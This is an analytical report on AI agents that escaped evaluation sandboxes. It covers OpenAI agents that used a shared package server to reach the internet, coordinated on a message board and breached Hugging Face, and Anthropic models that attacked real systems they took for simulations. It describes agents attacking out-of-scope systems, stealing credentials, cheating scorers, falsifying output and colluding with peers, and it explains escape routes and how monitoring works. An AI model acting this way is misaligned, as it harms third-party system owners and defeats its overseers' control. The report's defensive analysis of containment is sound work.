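OpenAI has similar evidence from a much larger set of runs. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 198 have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Some may be impossible and others just very hard, and an agent cannot easily tell which. Confirming before a run that a task has a solution within its scope is therefore a sensible precaution, and Anthropic now asks its evaluators to do this.

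### Instructions instead of claims

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had misinformed the models about their environment. In a later assessment, last updated on 10 September, it withdrew much of that excuse. It now also blames biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

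In the most informative experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from its original run, without the history, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described about 1% of them that way. The model could evidently recognise the real internet, but something in the context of the run interfered. However, the copies were asked directly, unlike the original model. The researchers also removed Anthropic's false statement about internet access along with the rest of the context, so the experiment does not separate the effect of that statement from the effect of the model's commitment to its plan.

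Anthropic now advises evaluators to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The advice makes sense even if the false claim was only part of the cause. A model told it has no internet access that then reaches a website can conclude either that the claim was wrong or that the website is fake, and only the second conclusion lets it continue. An instruction not to use the internet applies whether or not the model has internet access.

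Replays of the Opus 4.7 attack support the advice, although they do not compare the two wordings directly. Telling the model what it was not allowed to do changed its behavior far more than giving it better evidence about what was real. With nothing changed, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. When researchers inserted a registration record showing that the company's web domain was years old, the rate was 67%. A banner on the company's system that denied access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read information, without changing anything. When a note from the operator prohibited access, the model left the company alone in every replay.

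The effect of an instruction can fade quickly. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, researchers inserted a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had received, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without the reminder it never stopped. A scope statement usually appears only once, at the start, and this run had nearly 1,900 actions. The replays began close to a harmful act, when the model was already committed to its plan, so they may understate the effect of a clear scope from the first turn. Developers could have the *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools, repeat the scope before every command, but the replays do not show whether repetition would keep working over hundreds of turns.

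In AISI's test with live internet access, the prompt left out part of the scope. According to OpenAI, it identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the range. Mythos 5 also acted without authorisation on the live internet in AISI's testing. AISI regards the missing instruction as only a potential contributing cause. It counted 122 runs with seven models, and the violations were not spread evenly across them.

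### How well models keep to stated limits

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside its scope while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the light, generic prompts used for research models. OpenAI describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, its coding tool, in another. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result does not show how much of the fall comes from stated limits, but it does suggest that OpenAI had been running its research agents without an easy and effective precaution.

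The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in tests at AISI, a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. The attacks were simulated, and nobody had asked for them. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities, and that it sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without a human's approval.

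OpenAI, however, describes Astra as the better behaved of the two models. Its system card, the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol and drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's safety overview adds that Astra is much less likely to take excessive access or get round controls in realistic office and browsing work.

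| Test | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Compromise of systems outside the scope | More than 100-fold lower with production harness and prompt |
| AISI, simulated supply chain | A completed attack on out-of-scope targets | GPT-6 Astra 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3% |
| OpenAI, internal coding tasks | Flags for more serious misaligned behavior | Astra about half as many as Sol |
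| Anthropic, simulated capture-the-flag | At least one severely harmful action | Mythos 5 82% of runs, Opus 5 31%, Mythos 5.1 33% |

These results are consistent with each other. OpenAI's 100-fold figure compares two set-ups, whereas AISI's percentages compare two models in one set-up, so dividing 29.2% by 100 would not give Astra's rate in production. AISI's figures also depend on skill, because the agent had to complete the attack, so Sol may have tried more often than 6.3% of the time and sometimes failed. Most ordinary coding tasks offer little reason to attack anybody, so a low rate of flags across 54,000 of them is weak evidence of how an agent would behave on a hard security task with the classifiers off.

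The kind of target also seems to matter. Sol did worse than Astra in OpenAI's decoy test, reversing the earlier ranking, because only Sol attacked the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI may have trained Astra well against the behavior that caused the Hugging Face incident without making it equally careful about open-source maintainers. Test awareness could also explain part of the difference. Either way, good results on one kind of boundary do not prove that a model respects another.

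New versions do not always improve on the last. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) covers OpenAI's decision to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to hold back a product over this problem. It does not measure how often the model strayed, or show whether it strayed more often than GPT-6 Astra or whether OpenAI had raised its standard. Holding back the public release also does not by itself limit what a model may do inside the company.

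Anthropic's newer models also had mixed results. Anthropic gave its models a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the stated scope, and counted acts such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did these things far less often than Mythos 5, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did them even less often, at 21% and 22%. The models ranked differently in a separate test of whether they would try to leave their sandbox: the rates were 59% for Mythos 5, 48% for Opus 4.7, 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1.

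Anthropic warns against reading the percentages as rates for ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. A more serious limitation is that in every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did severe harm, the model had correctly stated that its environment was simulated. The test cannot show what the same model would do if it reached a real system and wrongly concluded that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did with PyPI. The sample statement therefore forbids attacks on other systems even if the agent thinks they are simulated.

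How well a model keeps to its limits also depends on training decisions that its operator never sees. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. An evaluator who gave both versions the same scope statement could have got different results without knowing why.

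Even a 100-fold reduction can leave several violations in a large evaluation. Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. A rate 100 times lower would still produce about five attacks in a single pass through ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Even a few violations can do harm, since a single run of Mythos 5 put malicious code on 15 real systems.

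## Which systems the agent can reach

When an agent leaves its scope, the damage it can do depends on which systems it can reach, directly or through another service. The *intended reach* of a run is the set of systems its designers meant the agent to contact, and the *actual reach* is the set it could contact if it tried. Reviewers usually work from a diagram or a configuration file, which describes the intended reach.

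The systems an agent can reach may differ from those it is meant to reach because of an ordinary mistake. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, the agents were meant to reach only a few practice machines but could also reach the whole public internet. The faulty router in AISI's Zero Energy range is a milder example. An engineer can find mistakes like these fairly easily by logging in to the agent's machine and trying to open a web page. A path that runs through a service the agent is supposed to use is much harder to find.

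### Indirect paths

An agent's machine may have no internet connection but still be able to request software packages from an internal server. The server keeps copies of popular packages and downloads others from the internet when the agent requests them. If the agent can get the server to fetch something other than a package, or to send something out, the agent effectively has internet access.

A firewall around the agent's machine does not prevent this, because its rules allow traffic to the package server. A firewall at the edge of the network is also configured to let the server's downloads through, since the server needs them.

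Agents in different runs can exchange messages through the same server if one can leave anything there that another can read, even though neither can contact the other's machine.

A reviewer can look for such paths by first listing every system that the agent's machine can contact. The reviewer then assumes that the agent takes control of each one, adds everything those systems can contact, and repeats this until no new systems appear. Assuming control is reasonable for an agent that can find zero-days, though it would be far too pessimistic for ordinary software. If any system on the list has an open internet connection, the list grows to include the whole internet, so the main purpose of the exercise is to find those systems and cut them off.

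### OpenAI's research environment before July

OpenAI ran its cyber evaluations with a separate container for each run, an isolated space on a shared computer. It supplied tools such as a command line and a browser, and set the network rules separately. These rules varied by task. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or package downloads. Browsing went through a centrally controlled web cache. Downloads went through Artifactory, the package server described earlier, so containers did not have to contact public package registries directly.

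This design reduced direct contact with the outside and made package downloads more reliable. But every container that needed packages had to reach the server, and the server had to reach the internet. Many runs also shared one credential for the server.

The shared credential let agents use the server to communicate without breaking into it. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. Their permissions allowed this, although it was well outside their intended reach. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

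OpenAI rebuilt the server after an outage in early July, blocked the paths it knew agents had abused, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents got out through a different flaw and set up a new message board on the same server. Despite the repairs, many supposedly separate runs could still contact one shared server, which could still contact the internet.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

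An agent can get around a working barrier by an indirect path, as happened on 9 July. An agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then exploited the package server and reached the internet through it.

Once outside, the agents used each credential they found to reach more systems. On 10 July an agent discovered 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On 11 July agents exploited weaknesses in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded data and ran their own commands on a production worker, one of the machines that handle datasets for the live service. Less than 13 hours later they had administrative access across several of the company's clusters (groups of machines run as a unit). They also took credentials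 for its private network, which gave them access to data not exposed to the public internet.

OpenAI's account of the damage covers several owners:

| Owner | What the agents reached |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 production workers, where they ran commands; full control of at least one production machine; four private code repositories, which they downloaded; production credentials and limited internal data |
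| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | An application, which they took over and used as a relay |
| A user of a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | An account, where they kept credentials and attack files |
| OpenAI | Administrator access to the package server and, on 19 July, to a cluster in its research environment |

Agents also altered a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed a change to the company's software. Nobody merged the change, so it never reached the live service. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

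A developer can know little in advance about what an agent can reach on the open internet. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Modal customer had left its application open for anyone on the internet to run code in, and that the incident did not compromise Modal's own platform. No reviewer at OpenAI could have listed that application as a reachable target before the run. An agent with internet access can reach every unprotected system and leaked password online, so a developer has to control the agent's outbound connections.

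Access can also pass from one run to a later one. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation using a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and used it to regain administrator access. The same day, agents created public entry points that could have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to traffic from the internet. A developer therefore has to clear shared storage between runs and block incoming connections as well as outgoing ones.

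### How many agents took part, and what they knew

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to be isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found the main message board and used it between 8 and 13 July to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

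Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Most of the agents that found the board had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat, so this figure is a poor guide to what a randomly chosen agent would do. It does suggest that very few agents like these held back once they were in contact with each other.

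Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected the results to help the others on the board and were generally inclined to help their "peers". A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes one agent that declined after concluding that another agent's uploads were malicious. By then, only the agents' own restraint could have kept them from attacking Hugging Face over the open connection, and it failed in nearly every case.

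The agents' main aim was to learn how the evaluation scored them. Greenblatt (2026) writes that they developed a universal cheat within four hours. They then spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

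The message board also made the agents more capable as a group. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that the rest could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues think even a long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. A developer that assesses one agent in one sandbox would therefore underestimate what a thousand agents sharing a server can do.

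OpenAI set the dates for this investigation, and the agreed list of seven questions left out the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the security compromise. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some commenters on LessWrong argued that an investigation on these terms was far too narrow or could not count as independent. Their criticism matters most for the subjects that OpenAI excluded. For example, the figures of 41 workers and four repositories come from OpenAI, and the investigators did not check them.

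The evidence for the number of messages, which comes from a copy of the board itself, is stronger than the evidence for the agents' motives. The findings about motives depend on about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the researchers had to have AI models read much of the material. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified output, because agents had learned to make one command look like another. The falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

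### Why two barriers can fail as one

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate how much protection a shared service can remove. Suppose a sandbox and a firewall each fail once in 100 attempts to get past them. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1/100 × 1/100 of attempts, or once in 10,000.

Now suppose both barriers depend on the same package server, and an agent that takes over the server gets past both. The agent takes over the server once in 200 attempts, which accounts for half of each barrier's failures. Each barrier still fails once in 100 attempts, but the agent now gets past both about once in 200.

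| Invented figures | Independent barriers | Barriers that share a server |
|---|---|---|
| One particular barrier fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Both barriers fail | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| Expected escapes in 20,000 attempts | 2 | About 100 |
| All barriers fail after the developer adds a third of the same kind | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 200 |

An engineer who tests each barrier separately will not find the problem, because the measured failure rate will be 1 in 100 in both columns. Adding a third barrier that depends on the same server provides almost no extra protection. The developer has to remove the server or make sure that an agent that controls it cannot use it to get past the other barriers.

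Even with independent barriers, the calculation gives two escapes in 20,000 attempts, and it assumes that agents learn nothing from earlier attempts. OpenAI's agents shared what they learned on a message board, so one agent's success could be enough for all of them. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's data and another posted a working copy of the method, hundreds turned to it.

OpenAI similarly concluded from the breach that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that nobody should assume any one of them is fully robust. A reviewer can test for independence by checking each pair of controls for a single thing that would defeat both, such as an administrator account, a piece of software or a configuration file.

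### Isolation since July

Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media that security boundaries have to be in the infrastructure, "outside the agent's reasoning". OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to put them there, starting with the shared services.

OpenAI first blocked its research sandboxes from using the package server, then removed the server from that environment. It also required every run there to use a virtual machine. Containers on the same computer share the core of its operating system, so an agent that finds a flaw in that core may escape its container and reach the rest of the machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and an agent that takes control of it still has to break through another layer of software to reach the computer underneath.

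In August OpenAI described two separate layers of network control for high-risk runs, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. New technical controls are meant to stop an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network boundary. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that remain. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the aim as preventing an agent that compromises one run or one supporting service from automatically getting access to the wider network.

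Even after these changes, a model found a way out of its offline environment on 20 September by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training and set teams of its most cyber-capable models to attack its research environments. According to the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the models found zero-days, ways out of virtual machines and a channel between isolated agents through shared processor hardware. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences and restarted training on 1 October.

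OpenAI's main reported result is that the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". They may still have found routes that were difficult to exploit or where the monitors would have noticed them, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* does list "novel paths to the internet" among the findings. As the hardware channel shows, two runs on the same processor are not fully isolated even with no network between them. Putting the riskiest runs on separate machines would remove that channel but cost more.

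OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the current rule is that frontier training has no live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate it from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the cluster off from the internet. The perimeters are the most important protection against indirect paths, because an agent that takes over a shared service in the cluster still can't reach the internet if nothing there is connected to it.

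The rule applies to training, but the Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation. OpenAI has also strengthened containment for evaluations, but it says only that most of them can run without internet access, so some may still have a connection. Allowing a connection for a cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards would recreate the most dangerous part of the July arrangement.

Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now calls for cyber evaluations to run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and for someone to verify this configuration before each one. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, because the model runs elsewhere. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox so that the agent cannot take them. Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing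 traffic by default and has retired some shared internal services.

Repeating the check before every evaluation is worthwhile because networks keep changing. OpenAI observes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so an isolated environment may be open a few days later. The check should run from the agent's own position and try to reach the internet and each internal service, since a configuration file records only what an engineer meant to set up. Such a check would have found the open connection behind Anthropic's July incidents. It would probably have missed OpenAI's indirect path, because a direct connection to the internet correctly failed there.

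Finding an indirect path requires the tracing described above or a deliberate attempt to escape. Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model being tested look for weaknesses in its sandbox and then try to get out, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is sensible because it tests the barriers against the model they have to contain. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

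Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The September escape supports their view, since it followed two months of hardening by a company that knew what to look for. OpenAI now says that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools. But monitoring works much better when the agent is confined to a closed network, because an agent that sets off an alarm while still inside has not yet harmed anyone else.

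### When research needs packages or live pages

Cutting off the internet makes some research harder. A coding agent may need a package that nobody thought to supply. A developer that wants an agent to book travel or compare prices has to train it to use websites, which change constantly and react to what the visitor does. The engineering is also expensive. In August OpenAI wrote that its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

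Packages are the easier problem, since the developer can copy them into each sandbox beforehand and a person can add missing ones between runs. Giving each run a separate copy also prevents agents from leaving messages for one another. Some runs will fail because an obscure package is missing, but that is far less serious than having a server that connects thousands of agents to each other and to the internet.

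OpenAI has built a cached version of the web, which it calls an offline world, where models can browse, search and use applications. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that the company will also use simulated internet environments. OpenAI says models don't need live access for training or for most evaluation. It has not published a comparison of models trained with and without live pages, so outsiders cannot tell how much ability models lose without them.

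A web cache protects outsiders only if it serves nothing but stored pages. OpenAI's earlier cache could pass requests on to live sites, and on 26 May agents used it, together with exposed credentials, to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. Under the new rules, high-risk runs may use only cached pages, while other research can get live pages case by case. A reviewer told that an agent browses "through a cache" should therefore find out what happens when the agent requests a page the cache does not hold.

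Offline training may make a model quicker to assume that a real website is a copy, because it has only browsed copies. Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it took the real PyPI for part of a simulation. No published experiment has tested whether offline training makes this mistake more common. Until one does, the possibility is a reason to keep explicit limits in the prompt, but only a weak reason to restore live access, since an agent that makes the mistake offline cannot harm a real site.

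Some evaluations will still need the real internet. Anthropic allows for this, but for tests of its unreleased models it first works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. That is rightly a demanding condition for an agent that can act within seconds. Very few experiments need both live access and an agent without safeguards, so developers can avoid most of the conflict by keeping the two apart. A test of whether an agent can book a flight needs live pages but no offensive task, so it can run with the cyber safeguards on. Testing how well an agent breaks into computers requires turning the safeguards off, but the targets can be practice machines on a closed network.

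## Who approves a run, and on what evidence

Before an agent starts, someone has to decide whether the run needs a live connection or a model with its safeguards off. Developers have published far more about how they review models than about how they review individual runs. A release review comes too late to stop an agent from breaking into other people's systems during testing.

### The argument for deciding in advance

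The argument for prior approval has four premises:

1. The agent can harm systems that belong to other people.
2. The barriers around it may fail.
3. Stopping the agent later does not undo the harm.
4. The researcher who wants the result is badly placed to judge a risk that falls on somebody else.

If all four hold, someone other than the researcher should decide before the run starts. If only the first three hold, there is still reason to decide carefully in advance, but the researcher could do so alone.

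The July incidents establish that some models can do this kind of harm. Whether a new model can is often unknown, because the purpose of the run is to find out. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the research model behind most of the attack. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. An approver who shared this estimate would have let the run go ahead. It is safer to assume the greatest ability that the evidence does not rule out, and OpenAI already does so in some decisions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, describes treating models as past a capability threshold when the company could not rule that out.

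Barriers can fail too. OpenAI's agents got out in July through a package server, and another agent got out in September through a DNS error after two months of hardening. But some set-ups are much less likely to fail than others. In a range with no outside connection, an agent has to defeat several barriers before it can touch anyone else's system. Approval for such a run can be quick, which partly answers the complaint that reviews slow research down.

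A slow intrusion leaves time to intervene, though stopping the agents can sometimes come too late. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the July agents through its newer monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A responder who acted on that alert within a day could have prevented the breach. The replay is a favourable test, however, because OpenAI built the system after studying the incident.

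Other acts leave almost no time to respond. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but fifteen systems had already installed it. Some harm also can't be undone. An owner can change a stolen password but can't recall a customer list that someone has copied. An approver should therefore look for single actions, such as publishing a package or sending out data, that would do lasting harm before anyone could respond.

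The premise about the researcher is the easiest to dispute. The researcher usually understands the set-up better than anyone else, and an approver from the same company shares its interest in getting results and may share its mistakes. The underestimate that Pachocki described was the company's, so a second employee might well have repeated it. Neither the researcher nor the approver would bear the harm. A second person can insist on evidence for what the researcher assumes, such as that a network connection is closed, but this helps only if approval depends on specific evidence rather than general confidence in a colleague.

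### Why approval cannot replace authorisation

A developer that approves a run accepts the cost and the risk to its own network and reputation, but it has no right to accept risk on behalf of another system's owner.

Internal review, however thorough, cannot make an attack on someone else's server legitimate if the owner never agreed to it. If it could, a criminal gang could legitimise its attacks by setting up a review committee. A developer's good intentions do not replace the owner's agreement either, though they may affect how people judge the attack afterwards.

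Asking the owner also has practical benefits that internal approval does not provide. The owner may be the only one who knows that a test server shares a database with a live shop, or that last night's backup failed. An owner who has agreed to a test can also name a contact and tell the security team what to expect.

A system owner's consent to an attack does not replace the developer's approval. A company can invite an agent to attack its website, but it cannot promise that the agent will stay there, so the developer still has to check the agent's other connections. The consent also covers only what the owner controls. In July, OpenAI's agents took over an application that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Neither could have authorised an attack on what belonged to the other, whether the customer's data or Modal's platform.

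Permission is harder to get for systems that nobody meant the agent to reach. OpenAI could not have asked the owner of every system on the internet before its July evaluation. The researcher should therefore show the approver that the owner of each intended target has agreed and that the agent cannot reach any other system.

### How OpenAI reviews models

At OpenAI, decisions about dangerous capabilities go through the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps:

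1. Staff run automated evaluations of a model and send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, High or Critical, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk.
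4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or finds the safeguards insufficient.
5. The company's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

This process suits product releases much better than research runs. It applies to deployments, which can include important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. But evaluations come before the deployment decision, and the framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. The runs with the fewest safeguards therefore take place before the review, because they produce the evidence for it. OpenAI can review an earlier version of a model if it expects severe risk during development, but that depends on OpenAI forecasting the risk correctly.

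The framework also sets a very high bar for "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face breach fell far short of that. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers lesser harms. That coverage is necessary because a reviewer who applied only this definition could have approved the July evaluation without making a mistake.

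OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not defined that standard. It had no Critical model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

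This rule became relevant in August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its stricter requirements, not all work on the model. Those requirements included isolated testing, restricted network and tool access, and stronger protection of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later it classified Astra as Critical and, as Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule depends on whether the stricter requirements amount to the missing standard, and OpenAI itself was the judge of that. It is unclear whether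 the rewritten framework is now in force.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lets OpenAI approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but requires it to document why and to include foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. This requirement would also work well for single runs, where an approval for a cyber evaluation could list conditions such as a stronger model or a change to the network. The framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

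According to its account of managing frontier risk, by November OpenAI had placed a safety review between research and internal deployment, and another between internal deployment and release. The move to internal deployment matters most here because it gives an agent much wider access. Staff may give the model broader internet access and access to the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, protections in the surrounding system and live monitoring.

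A model can pass such a review and still fail in ways its developer did not expect. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. This experience is a good reason to approve internal use for a few people first and decide on wider use later.

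### Safety cases

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment, and defines a "safe enough" system as one that poses no unacceptable risk. Unlike a checklist, a safety case has to connect the evidence to a claim. For example, a record that the firewall was on is evidence, but someone still has to explain why a working firewall means that the agent cannot reach a particular server.

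In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behavior. Less than two months later, its Control Room system required an approved safety case for every research job that involves agents. An approved case at OpenAI may therefore be much less rigorous than the name suggests. The requirement is still valuable because it applies to jobs as well as models, and because software can refuse a job that lacks an approved case.

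In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed common industry standards for models that would require companies to show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play. Even if enforced, these checks would not catch a badly configured run of a model that had passed its last check months earlier.

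### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic says its August 2026 Risk Report covers how it monitors its internal coding agents and the controls that accompany the monitoring, including sandboxes or classifiers for the most autonomous agents and automated review of changes to infrastructure code. Such a report helps outsiders judge the company's general controls, but it does not determine whether a particular run may start.

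Anthropic handles external evaluations that need internet access case by case. Its post does not specify who makes the final decision or what evidence would prove that staff can reliably halt a stray run. Anthropic's requirement for training is clearer. After its month-long freeze in April, a repaired training environment needed a new certification before it could be used in another run.

*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes a Google DeepMind rule for models that reach an alert threshold for a capability. Corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan. The quoted rule contains nothing about internal research runs, so we cannot tell from it whether a Google researcher needs approval to start one.

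ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to internal models and systems. Their assessments complement OpenAI's safety cases, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. None of the tasks described there includes approving or refusing a run.

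### What evidence an approver should ask for

The sample scope statement describes the Larkfield Freight exercise, in which an agent attacks three virtual machines in a sandbox. A short safety case for that exercise could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot break out of its machine. | A supervised escape attempt by the same model | A stronger model or a change to the sandbox |
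| The agent cannot reach outside systems. | Connection attempts from the agent's own position, and a trace of indirect paths | Any change to the network or a shared service |
| The task has a solution within the scope. | A known solution that works in this environment | A change to the task, or a target that is down |
| Every target's owner has agreed. | Records showing that the developer owns all three machines | A rented or shared system among the targets |
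| Staff would notice a violation in time. | A replay of a past incident, and a planted violation that the monitor must catch | A monitor that is off or has an outdated scope |

Anthropic asks its evaluators to have the model try to escape its sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. Ideally, they would test this at length before starting an evaluation, which may involve thousands of runs. The escape attempt also needs approval, since it is a run by an offensive agent. That approval is easy to give because Anthropic's other conditions, no internet connection and ideally a second sandbox, limit the harm a successful escape could do.

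Failed escape attempts are much weaker evidence that a sandbox is secure than a successful escape is that it has a hole. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 5,000 agents that tried equally hard would produce about 50 escapes. This figure is too high for an ordinary evaluation, where most agents never try to escape. But a lone agent in an escape test lacks the help that OpenAI's agents gave each other in July, so the test can make a sandbox look stronger than it is.

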